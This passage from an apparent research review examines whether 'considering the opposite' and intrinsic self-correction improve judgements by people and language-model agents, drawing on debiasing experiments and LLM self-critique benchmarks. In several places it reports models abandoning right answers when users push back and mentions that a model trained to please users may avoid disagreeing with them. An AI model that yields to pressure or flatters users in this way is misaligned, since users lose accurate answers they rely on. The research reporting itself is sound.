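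With enough hypotheses at the start, agents explored better, gave more accurate answers, and did as well under the two-blicket rule as under the other rule. The results are encouraging, but the procedure changes several things at once. Ordinary code, instead of the model, works out which hypotheses the evidence contradicts. The model is also instructed to disprove hypotheses, so the procedure partly relies on disconfirmation.

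Another problem with the comparison is that the prompt for writing hypotheses includes a hint about the possibility that the models tended to overlook. It instructs the model to consider only rules in which one or all of the blickets must be on the machine, while the ordinary prompts mention only "some hidden rule". The hint probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since performance kept improving as the starting list grew and the hint stayed the same. But a proper comparison would also give the hint to the ordinary agents.

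Later systems rely less on the model's judgement to choose tests. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) has a small model generate many hypotheses and, while confidence is low, picks experiments for which those hypotheses predict different results. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) gives each hypothesis a probability, updates it with Bayes' rule, and calculates which experiment would be most valuable.

If every cause on the agent's list involves the database and the real cause lies elsewhere, even a perfect choice of tests will only find the least bad database explanation. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier work on the blicket task and similar problems and concludes that no system tested had shown it could revise its set of hypotheses when that set proved inadequate. *Model Discovery Agent* tries to do this by asking a language model for new hypotheses whenever the existing ones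 fit the data too badly.

How well that works will depend on the model. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system in which agents record, refine and merge hypotheses until they reach a verdict on each. Weaker models proposed fewer hypotheses, and GPT-4.1 revised its first ideas at most once.

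## How well considering the opposite works in people

Chamberlin's remedy for attachment to one explanation was to consider several. Psychologists have also tested a simpler remedy, "consider the opposite", which is to ask people how their current judgement could be wrong. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) lists confirmation bias, anchoring and framing (the effect of wording on decisions) among the biases this technique has reduced. The evidence is good for numerical estimates but much weaker for beliefs that people care about.

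### The original experiments

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Francis Bacon had noticed this failure more than three centuries earlier. Lord and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments with 150 participants.

The first experiment measured bias in how people weigh new evidence about the death penalty, which psychologists call biased assimilation. A supporter of the death penalty who reads a study finding that it deters murder could consider the opposite by asking whether the study would seem as convincing if it had found no deterrent effect. The second experiment looked at how people test an impression of someone's personality, as in the extrovert interviews that Klayman and Ha discussed.

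Lord and colleagues prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the fairness instruction did.

An instruction to be fair puts more pressure on people to appear unbiased than an instruction to consider the opposite, so if the participants had only wanted to please the experimenters, the fairness instruction should have worked at least as well. As with Think-in-Opposites in Wason's number puzzle, a specific procedure worked better than a general instruction. But the two experiments had 150 people in total and several conditions each, so the groups were small and the size of the effect is uncertain.

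### Reasons against one's own answer

In 1980, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people list arguments against an answer they had just chosen, which made them less overconfident. Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, cite Koriat and colleagues' explanation that people neglect the evidence against their choice, so making it more noticeable reduces overconfidence.

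Listing objections can make people's confidence more accurate without improving their answers. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, feels 90% sure of each answer and gets 75 right. If listing objections lowers her confidence to 75% on every question, her confidence will match her accuracy, but she will still have 25 wrong answers and won't know which they are. An agent that became less confident in this way would give users a better estimate of how often it is wrong, but it would make just as many errors.

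Hirt and Markman found in 1995 that thinking about any other outcome had similar benefits to considering the exact opposite, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, which adds that there is little evidence on whether the strategy improves clinical reasoning. A search agent can therefore consider alternatives that are easier to look up. In the invented outage, it would know what to search for if it asked "What if a surge of visitors caused it?" rather than "What if the upgrade didn't cause it?"

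### A used car and two numbers

The strongest evidence for considering the opposite comes from research on anchoring. In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a number that a wheel of fortune had supposedly picked. The average estimate was 45% among people who saw 65% and 25% among people who saw 10%.

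Anchoring is hard to prevent. Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that offering a prize for the best estimate did not reduce it, and neither did warning people that the anchor would distort their estimates and in which direction. Lou and Sun also found that GPT-4o still followed a prediction they had told it to ignore.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested considering the opposite on experts. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent to 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years of experience, and said he needed to know its value to decide whether to repair it. He told some of them that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000. He also told half of the experts that a friend considered this figure too high or too low, and asked them, "What would you say argues against this price?"

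Without that question, experts who had heard the high figure valued the car at 3,563 marks on average, and those who had heard the low one valued it at 2,520. With the question, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783. The gap shrank by two thirds, from 1,043 marks to 347.

The experts also learned from the question that a friend thought the first figure was too high or too low, so some of the change in their estimates may be reasonable trust in a second opinion. It is also unclear whether the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Among experts who had heard the high figure, the question moved the average estimate closer to 3,300 but further from 4,500.

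Nagtegaal and colleagues ran a much larger test online, with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants set a maximum number of days for answering emails from citizens, and rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100. Each task included a high or low figure as an anchor, and half of the participants had to give two reasons why that figure was inappropriate. All four comparisons went in the expected direction, with effects from d = 0.23 to d = 0.76.

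| Task | Gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups | Gap after listing reasons against the anchor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a used car | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
| Days allowed for answering an email | 20.0 days | 13.8 days | 31% |
| Employee's performance rating | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |

The technique clearly weakens an anchor's influence without removing it. But the survey question specified whether the anchor was too high or too low. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose this wording because it had worked better in an earlier experiment than asking for reasons in general. A developer can't give an agent the same help without already knowing in which direction its answer is wrong.

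The survey tasks also had no correct answers, so the results measure how much the anchor influenced people, not how accurate they were. In the rating task, the anchor was the employee's score from the previous year, which is real information about the employee, so ignoring it completely could be a mistake.

Results in a business setting were less consistent. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people who had seen a high past score for a supplier rated it lower on cost after considering the opposite (d = −0.33). They also put their chance of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% without the technique. Their ratings of the supplier's service did not change significantly.

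### A push in one direction

Mussweiler and Strack's second experiment tested the effect of arguing for an anchor as well as against it. They asked 31 students to estimate the chance that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, would win the next election, and the chance that his opponent Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run. Before each estimate, the students saw an anchor of 20% or 80% and read that it had been picked at random. One group then listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three arguments that it would not, and a third listed none.

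Arguing that an event would happen raised students' estimates by about half a standard deviation, and arguing that it would not happen lowered them by about as much, whether the students had seen a figure of 20% or 80%. Students who had seen 80% still gave higher estimates than those who had seen 20%, and listing arguments did not significantly change the gap. Students who had seen 20% and then argued that the event would not happen gave the lowest estimates.

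Listing arguments therefore seems to push a judgement towards whatever the person has just argued. The push cancels a bias in the opposite direction, but it can also make a good estimate worse. Mussweiler and Strack warn in a note that people may correct for an influence that does not exist and so distort an accurate judgement.

An agent that always argues against its draft answer faces the same problem. If 90% of its drafts are right, 90% of the time it will be arguing against a right answer. Neither of the two experiments measured whether such arguments are strong enough to overturn right answers.

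### Two reasons or ten

Asking for more counter-arguments can make the technique less effective. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied this in 2002 with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. According to Nagtegaal and colleagues, listing two reasons reduced the bias, but listing ten did not.

The usual explanation is that people treat the ease of finding reasons as evidence. Someone who quickly thinks of two objections to a belief may assume there are plenty more, while someone who gets stuck on the sixth may decide there isn't much to be said against it. When Nagtegaal and colleagues tested their question on academics and public employees, the participants said that the first two reasons were easy and the third was harder, so the researchers settled on asking for two.

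How hard it is to think of arguments against a belief can indicate whether the belief is right, if people are asked for only a few. The car experts thought of 2.67 arguments on average against the high price but only 1.33 against the low one. Mussweiler and Strack suggest that the low price was more reasonable, and the average estimate across all four groups, 2,999 marks, was much closer to it. If people are asked for ten arguments, the difficulty is no longer informative because almost everyone will struggle, whether the belief is right or wrong.

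A language model can usually write ten objections as fluently as two, so it may not conclude, as people can when they struggle to think of objections, that its answer must be right. It also lacks the useful signal that people get from difficulty. A long list could instead make the model doubt a correct answer, if ten versions of one weak objection sway it as repeated claims can in RAG. The advice to stop at two is based on how people experience effort, so a developer would have to find the best number for a model by experiment.

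Expertise may matter too. Zenker (2016) tested a related technique, giving reasons, on the legal question of whether a witness's earlier conviction affected his credibility. Giving reasons slightly reduced bias among Swedish judges but had a negative effect among 372 lay judges.

### Beliefs that people care about

Participants in the car experiment had little reason to defend a particular price. People have more reason to defend their political and moral beliefs, and the best recent test of considering the opposite on such beliefs had disappointing results.

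*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) is a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted the study's plan before seeing any results. This prevents researchers from changing their analysis to get a better result and journals from publishing only successes. The experiment compared a control group with three groups that each received a different remedy for confirmation bias: considering the opposite, learning about the bias, or receiving a message about social norms.

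The researchers measured two forms of the bias: selective exposure (the preference for information that agrees with one's views) and biased assimilation. The control group showed both. The social norms message reduced selective exposure, but there was little evidence that considering the opposite or learning about bias did. None of the three remedies significantly reduced biased assimilation.

The last result conflicts with the 1984 death penalty experiment, in which considering the opposite did reduce biased assimilation. But Lord and colleagues compared the technique with an instruction to be fair, while the newer experiment compared it with a control group. Finding little evidence of an effect also doesn't rule one out, especially a small one. Still, the newer result deserves more weight because its researchers committed to a plan in advance.

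Motivation might explain why the technique works less well on beliefs like these. In 2017, Frimer and colleagues ran five experiments on why liberals and conservatives avoid each other's opinions. Frimer told PsyPost that people stick to agreeable information because it makes them feel better and lets them share a sense of reality with others. Thinking of a counter-argument satisfies neither wish. A message about what other people approve of might satisfy them, which would fit the success of the social norms remedy.

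### Training

If a single instruction has limited effects, training might do more. *'Consider the Opposite'* (van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a preregistered study of 132 university students. Four of the five groups watched a video teaching the technique. One of these groups did nothing more, one also practised on problems, and two practised and received feedback, either as correct answers or as worked examples.

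Students who received feedback did better on confirmation bias problems than students who did not, and the kind of feedback made no difference. No group did better than the others on problems involving other biases. The test students took before the training was unreliable, and with about 26 students per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But the results give little reason to think that people can learn the habit just from hearing about it.

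Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, had better results with a more demanding exercise. They offered business students a detective game in which players search for a missing neighbour. Players commit to judgements, then receive personal feedback on their bias and training in looking for evidence against their hypotheses. A session lasted 80 to 100 minutes.

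In an apparently unrelated class, the students had to decide whether a motor racing team should enter a race. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The story and the potential winnings favour racing, and a graph of past engine failures at different temperatures looks inconclusive. Students have to compare it with a second graph, which shows the races without failures, to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

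Of the students who had already played the training game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. The paper's abstract reports a 29% reduction, but the difference between these figures is 13 percentage points, or about 19%. The training still seemed to help after six weeks or more, when 63.2% of trained students chose to race.

Sellier and colleagues let students pick their own sessions instead of randomly assigning who trained first, and those who had already trained scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. The researchers found the same result when they adjusted for such differences and when they looked only at the 94 students who trained within three days of the case. In that group, 48.0% of students who had already trained chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those who had not yet trained.

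A more serious limitation is that each student solved only one case, and in that case the tempting answer, to race, was wrong. Students who had simply become more cautious, or more suspicious of obvious answers, would also have done better. The training did make students less confident in their decisions, whichever option they chose. Measuring any harm from this caution or suspicion would take a second case in which the team should race.

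Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, used the same racing case as a training exercise for 71 analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and for 118 master's students. Both groups showed less confirmation bias after a 40-minute session than before it. The study had no untrained group, so part of the improvement could come from taking a similar test twice. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, average scores after training were still above 0.35 for the analysts and 0.45 for the students.

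*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review, is less encouraging about confirmation bias in particular. It combined 54 randomised trials covering 10,941 participants. The University of Queensland's press release about the review, *Change my mind* (2025), says that training can reverse erroneous thinking. Briefly's *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?* describes the average improvement as small but significant.

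That average covers many biases and many kinds of training, not only considering the opposite. Training hardly reduced confirmation bias, which surprised the researchers. Students could understand the bias and still look for information that agreed with them. Training with good feedback worked well against overconfidence, and educational games worked better than lectures.

Longer courses may reduce bias more. Bishop (2026) reports in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* on a semester-long programme that included practice in recognising where a rule of reasoning applies. Students who took it were less biased than students in other philosophy classes on every rule except the one against the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely). The effects were larger than d = 0.8 and lasted up to 16 months. If the students chose their own classes, some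 of the difference may have existed before the course.

### Search, weighing and final judgement

The table sorts the results by bias, by how much people cared about the belief, and by what the researchers measured. The second column, how much people cared, is a rough judgement based on the topic.

| Bias | How much people cared | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (Mussweiler and Strack; Nagtegaal and colleagues) | Little | Final estimate | Gap between anchor groups shrank by 31% to 67% |
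| Overconfidence (Koriat and colleagues) | Little | Confidence in an answer | Confidence fell |
| Hindsight bias (Sanna and colleagues) | Little | Final judgement | Two reasons helped, ten did not |
| Confirmation bias (Lord and colleagues) | Little | Search: how people test an impression of someone | Less bias than with "be fair" |
| Confirmation bias (Lord and colleagues) | A lot | Weighing: how people judge new evidence | Less bias than with "be fair" |
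| Confirmation bias (*Weakening the ideological immune system*) | A lot | Search: preference for agreeable information | Little evidence of an effect |
| Confirmation bias (*Weakening the ideological immune system*) | A lot | Weighing: how people judge new evidence | No significant effect |
| Confirmation bias, after game training (Sellier and colleagues) | Little | Final decision | 59% chose the wrong option, compared with 72% |

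The most dependable results come from people estimating numbers they cared little about. They relied on what they already knew or had in front of them and did not search for more information. These conditions are a poor match for a search agent, whose main problem may be that it never opened a relevant document.

Only two of the experiments in the table measured search, and their results conflict. How much people cared about the belief might explain the difference, but so might the choice of comparison group or the kind of search, since asking a person questions is not much like choosing what to read. An experiment that varied only how much people cared would help settle this.

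None of these studies reports both how often considering the opposite corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. Most of them began by giving people a misleading figure or a case with a tempting wrong answer. Moving away from the first impression therefore usually counted as an improvement, but an agent's first answer is often right.

### Human mechanisms that a model may not share

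Mussweiler and Strack explain anchoring by the facts people recall. People asked whether a car is worth more or less than 5,000 marks first test whether it is worth exactly that, and they recall facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind most easily when people estimate the value themselves. Listing objections to the 5,000-mark figure makes other facts just as easy to recall.

A language model doesn't recall facts in quite this way, but something similar could happen. Its answer depends on the text in its context, which includes any objections it has just written. This is a reason to expect that considering the opposite would influence a model, but also that it would push the model indiscriminately, as it did the students, even when the first answer was right. GPT-4's tendency to average two opposing predictions would fit this account.

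In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) list two other possible mechanisms. Considering the opposite may make people less certain, and it may stop them from judging an outcome as likely just because they can easily imagine it. A model can write that it is less certain without changing its answer, so a developer would need to check both its stated certainty and its answer.

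Politeness can also affect people's answers. A mechanic may hesitate to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, and being asked for reasons against the price gives him permission to say so. Mussweiler and Strack doubt that this explains their results, because the technique also raised estimates after the low price, when a higher estimate would hardly have offended anyone. But a model trained to please users could similarly avoid disagreeing with them, and explicitly asking it for objections might make it disagree more readily even if its reasoning stayed the same.

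The wish to avoid uncomfortable opinions may matter less for models. If considering the opposite fails on ideological questions because people don't want to hear the other side, that failure is weak evidence about how the technique would work for an agent investigating a server outage. The social norms message might also not work on models, if it worked on people by appealing to their desire to fit in.

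People may also forget to correct their biases, whereas a developer can put a reminder into every run of an agent. Sellier and colleagues describe an old objection to training, which is that people may correct their biases when something reminds them to, but not in ordinary life, where nothing does. An agent that is reminded must still know how to apply the reminder, and stating the principle may not be enough. Axt and To describe a study in which lessons in logic improved people's reasoning only when they combined abstract principles with specific examples.

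## Whether models can correct themselves without new evidence

Self-critique is an easy way to have a language model consider the opposite. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside help, including any hint about whether its draft is right. It corrects some mistakes, but researchers disagree about whether it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

### The 2023 finding and the replies

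In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again using the review. Almost every score fell. After one round, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% on school maths problems. GPT-3.5 lost less than a point on those problems, but dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

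Huang and colleagues showed that some of the large gains reported in earlier studies came from using the correct answers during the review. In those studies, a program compared the model's answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as they matched. The model could therefore retry wrong answers without the risk of changing right ones. With that help, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose to 89.7%. Models had a similar advantage in the mathematics test in *Failing to Falsify*, where they were told when they were wrong.

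In a writing task from another study, the review prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

They also pointed out that a review requires extra model calls, which a developer could use in other ways. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses, scored 83.0% on the maths problems. A majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

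Two other methods from 2023 give the reviewer a more specific task than looking for problems. As Huang and Deng describe them, Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions to verify its draft before giving a final answer, and CRITIC has it check and amend its output with outside tools. CRITIC doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because a tool can supply new evidence. Chain-of-Verification challenges them more directly, and Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, cite it as a case where a model's own criticism improved its answers. They also cite a 2024 review by Kamoi and colleagues, who were closer to the sceptics and argued that the literature often overstates self-correction because of impractical set-ups or unfair evaluations.

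### Where newer models succeed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that self-correction works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It does little for models that already reason at length, and it can still make answers worse on questions of judgement. The newest models in these studies, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, are about a year old.

Stav and colleagues tested five models on several kinds of task. The clearest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true or false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% correct without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100%.

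Gains were smaller on tasks that are harder to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. Within one large benchmark, gains were bigger on tasks that two other models had rated easier to verify (correlation 0.65). Stav and colleagues didn't compare the second look with a majority vote using the same amount of compute, so Huang and colleagues' objection about extra calls still applies.

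People seem to be better than models at correcting themselves without new evidence. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had models and non-expert annotators answer questions and then reconsider while looking at their first answers. On multiple-choice maths questions, the people improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five main models, improved from 94.8% to 95.3%, and the other four stayed level or got slightly worse. All five models became less accurate at guessing a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's squared error on this task rose by 29%, while the annotators' average error fell by 18%.

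Tao and colleagues explain the models' failure with information theory. They argue that a model that rereads its own answer without outside information cannot become less uncertain about the right one. But the annotators had no outside information either, and they improved. Checking a SAT solution also adds no information, yet it exposes mistakes. The argument holds for facts a model doesn't have, such as a change record it never opened, but not for conclusions it could still work out from what it has.

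### What reasoning models do unprompted

Reasoning models often go back over an answer without being asked. Kang, Deng and colleagues studied this in *First Try Matters* (2025), using eight models and five sets of maths problems. They located every point where a model had reached a possible answer, then checked whether its later reasoning, or reflection, changed that answer. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

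A good check should keep right answers, so the 90% figure is not a failure in itself. The small gain in accuracy is more informative. Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on examples containing either one reflection or six. Training on the examples with six raised accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all from better first answers. Training on reflection may therefore improve a model's reasoning without making it better at catching its own mistakes.

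The evidence is no more encouraging when models change approach partway through a solution, often with a phrase like "Wait, let's re-evaluate". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found such changes in about 6% of more than a million solutions by small models. Those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest, though hard problems may cause both the change of approach and the wrong answer.

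Counting visible changes of mind may understate how often models correct themselves. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that planted errors in models' reasoning about school maths problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, versions of DeepSeek-R1 left the planted error in the text but still gave the right final answer. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also found that a range of open models, including some without special training in long reasoning, recovered from planted errors.

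A model can probably correct a planted error more easily than one of its own. If someone changes 7 × 8 = 56 to 7 × 8 = 54 in a model's working, the model can still calculate the right product. But if it misread the question, it may misread it again when it checks its work.

### Why a second look can do harm

A review may achieve nothing because the reviewer has the same gaps as the writer, which lead to shared errors like that misreading. Shared errors don't explain why accuracy falls, which happens only when a review changes right answers to wrong ones. The best evidence on when reviews do this is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025).

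Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a supposed second model, along with that model's accuracy, and let it answer again. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half of the trials Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

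The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. When it could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed the answer. The difference between visible and hidden answers disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, so the model was sticking to its own answer rather than to any answer it was shown. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to their own visible answers.

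Yet opposing advice had too much influence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as probability theory prescribes. Suppose a model is 75% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56,

so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would take it to about 27%, and it would switch. Even advice described as no better than a coin toss was followed by a switch in more than half of the cases where the model had been less than about 77% confident. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because the model's answers vary at random.

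Advice that agreed with the model's choice changed its confidence by about the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model showed no confirmation bias in this test, because it didn't give supporting evidence extra weight. The model became more confident just from seeing what it had chosen.

A self-critique step usually shows a model its draft answer and asks it for criticism. Seeing the draft makes the model more likely to keep its answer, but the model may also give too much weight to any objection it writes, if it treats its own objections like another model's advice. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test objections the model had written itself.

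A request for a review can also look like a hint that the answer is wrong. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 67, because it dropped 72 right answers and corrected only 6 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 169 to 174. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed, from 131 to 132, but it fell to 49 when the follow-up was "You are wrong!"

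People tend to ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, so treating the question as a hint is often sensible in conversation. When it is added automatically after every draft, right or wrong, it carries no information about that draft. A model that still treats it as a hint will change too many answers.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested five differently worded review prompts with 11 open models on yes-or-no questions about a passage. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it the least, and compared with it, prompts that pushed harder for a change made more additional correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

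### The break-even condition

Whether a review pays off also depends on how often the first answer is right. Let a be the accuracy of the drafts, r the repair rate and h the harm rate. The share of drafts that are wrong is 1 − a, and the step repairs a fraction r of them. The share that are right is a, and the step ruins a fraction h of them. So

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah.

The step helps only if (1 − a)r > ah, which is the same as

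h / r < (1 − a) / a.

At 64% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.36 / 0.64, so the harm rate must stay below about 56% of the repair rate. At 95% accuracy, it is 0.05 / 0.95, and the limit falls to about 5%. In Huang and Deng's CounterRefine, 63.7% of drafts were right, which sets the limit at 57%. Its harm rate was only about 2.5% of its repair rate, well below that limit.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the same accounting to GPT-4's result from 2023. In a sample of 200 maths problems, GPT-4 had 191 right before the review and 183 after. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the review corrected at most nine and made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. Even if it had corrected all nine, making ten of the 191 right answers wrong would have lowered the score.

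The next table applies the condition to results from Stav and colleagues and from Zhang, ordered by first-answer accuracy. The fifth column gives the harm rate at which the step would have left accuracy unchanged, given its repair rate.

| Model and task | First-answer accuracy | Repair rate | Harm rate | Break-even harm rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | none | +25.5 points |
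| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 30.9% | +1.2 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causal reasoning | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 14.8% | +7.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 4.8% | +1.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 4.2% | −1.1 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school maths | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | −0.3 points |

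Llama 3.1 8B had so few right answers in its drafts that the review would have raised its accuracy even if it had spoiled all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro spoiled more than a quarter of its right answers, and its accuracy still rose slightly. If its drafts had been 80% accurate and it had fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, the review would have lowered its accuracy by about 19 points.

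Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the clearest example. Its repair rates on the two tasks were almost the same, and its harm rate was lower on school maths. But it gained 7.3 points on causal reasoning and lost slightly on maths, where far more of its first answers were right. The maths loss was only four questions out of 1,319, and many of the model's chains of thought hit a length limit before finishing, so the result might have been different with a higher limit.

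A stronger agent therefore needs a more selective review step. A review that helped last year's model can hurt this year's, even if the newer model is no worse at reviewing. A stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to repair, which would lower the limit on the harm rate further. The condition also treats making a correct answer wrong as no worse than leaving a wrong answer uncorrected. If a user considers it twice as bad, the limit is halved.

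More rounds of review don't solve the problem. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rarely kept rising after the first round or two, because a model might fix a mistake in one round and make another in a later one.

### Learning when to revise

A developer can reduce harm by having a model review only the drafts that seem to need it. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted their small models to reconsider when the models were uncertain, accuracy on a benchmark of 500 maths problems rose by 8.4 points. They measured uncertainty by how widely a model spread its probability over possible next words.

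Zhang trained filters to decide from the first response alone whether to ask for a revision. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% when it kept every answer, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% with the filter. But on causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, while with its filter the score stayed at 56.1%. A filter can evidently block helpful revisions as well as harmful ones. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, partly because some records don't show whether the test data were fully separate from the data used to tune the filters.

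*Return or Revise?* tests this more carefully. Its revisions draw on retrieved passages, so they aren't intrinsic self-correction, but the choice between keeping and revising a draft is the same. Llama 3.1 8B's drafts were right 47.4% of the time, and revising all of them raised accuracy to between 53.7% and 57.8%, depending on the retrieval method. Revising everything breaks even when draft accuracy a equals r / (r + h), where r is the repair rate and h is the harm rate. At the rates in this test, it would stop raising accuracy once about 73% to 80% of drafts were right.

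To train their predictor of useful revisions, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues produced a revision for every draft in their training data and graded both versions. The predictor estimates

(chance that revising repairs the draft) − (chance that revising ruins it).

With a threshold chosen on separate data, it kept at least 94% of the repairs on average. It gained 1.1 to 1.3 points over revising everything, which is 36% to 41% of what a perfect choice would have gained.

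A simpler approach is to revise the drafts that are probably wrong. Choosing them with a model trained to predict only whether the draft was right gained 0.6 to 1.1 points. Predicting the effect of the revision gained slightly more, but the difference was statistically reliable with only one of the three retrieval methods. Rules based on Llama's own estimate of how likely its draft was to be right revised 85% to 93% of drafts and gained less than 0.1 points.

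Most of the predictor's success depended on the retrieved passages. When Kashani Motlagh and colleagues hid them or swapped in passages for another question, the gain fell to about 0.2 points, partly because the revision used the passages and its effect was hard to predict without them. A self-critique step has no passages, so a predictor has only the question and the draft.

The benefit also depends on how much harm revision does. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model, ruined fewer drafts than Llama did. Even a perfect choice would have added only 1.2 to 1.6 points to its accuracy, and the trained predictor added 0.1 to 0.2.

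## Whether finding opposing evidence changes the answer

A search for opposing evidence can give an agent documents it had not opened, which a self-critique step cannot do, but the agent must then use what it finds. Some agents miss the evidence that would refute their answer, while others have it in context and still answer wrongly.

In ordinary searches, agents seem to fail slightly more often without finding the evidence than after finding it. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on 830 hard questions for which human annotators had marked the documents that contain the answer. Five of the agents retrieved none of these documents in 52% to 64% of their failures. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, retrieved at least one in 52% of its failures. Some of those failures may be due to wording, since about a fifth of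 Kimi K2.6's wrong answers closely resembled the right one.

These agents had no user's guess to follow, but they could still fixate on their own. In one question, they had to identify a state from several clues and name its state bird. The agent GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered "Himalayan monal". The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho.

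### A fictional author and a wrong guess

Xiao and Yu tested how a user's wrong guess affects each stage of a search. They built 200 small fictional worlds so that a model could not answer from memory and they would know which answer each document supported. In one world, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time correctly name Dagny Vantiel, while three later records credit Maren Corvane. The other documents are irrelevant.

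The agent has eight tool calls. A search uses one call and returns the titles and nine-word snippets of up to three documents. Opening a document in full also uses one call. Once the agent has used all eight calls, it must answer.

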